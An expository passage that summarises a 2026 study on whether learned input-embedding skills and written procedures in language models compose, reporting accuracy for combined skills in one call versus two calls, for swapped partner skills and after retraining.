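Compounding also requires skills to work in combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this mainly with learned input embeddings, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of a model's input. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model itself, until the model performs one operation. One such skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

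Most of these skills worked almost perfectly alone. When the model had to apply two of them in a single call, no model tested averaged above 7.6% accuracy. When it applied them in two calls, with the written result of the first given to the second, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. The second call also adds computation, so the written result may not explain the whole difference. Calling one function inside another works in a similar way, because the inner function returns a definite value, so DreamCoder's functions could build on each other reliably.

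Two skills that do the same job are not always interchangeable. In another test, the researchers trained skills alongside fixed partner skills, and the pairs reached a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. When they replaced the partners with separately trained skills for the same operations, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although each replacement was at least 90% accurate alone.

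Written instructions did better but didn't remove the problem. The researchers wrote documents with a procedure and two examples for six ways of editing a record, then asked for two edits in one call. With a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy was within 10 points of that with two separate calls for 17 of 29 pairs of edits. The documents worked well when the edits concerned different fields, but the model still failed on all six pairs that changed the same total and had to be applied in the right order. Two smaller models had more trouble. Current agents use far larger models and usually work in many steps, which is closer to making two separate calls.

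Retraining a skill can repair a combination, but the repair may not extend to others. On the smallest model, retraining with 256 examples per pair raised accuracy to 90.4% for the combinations used in training, but accuracy was 10.4% for pairs whose first skill was not included in the retraining.
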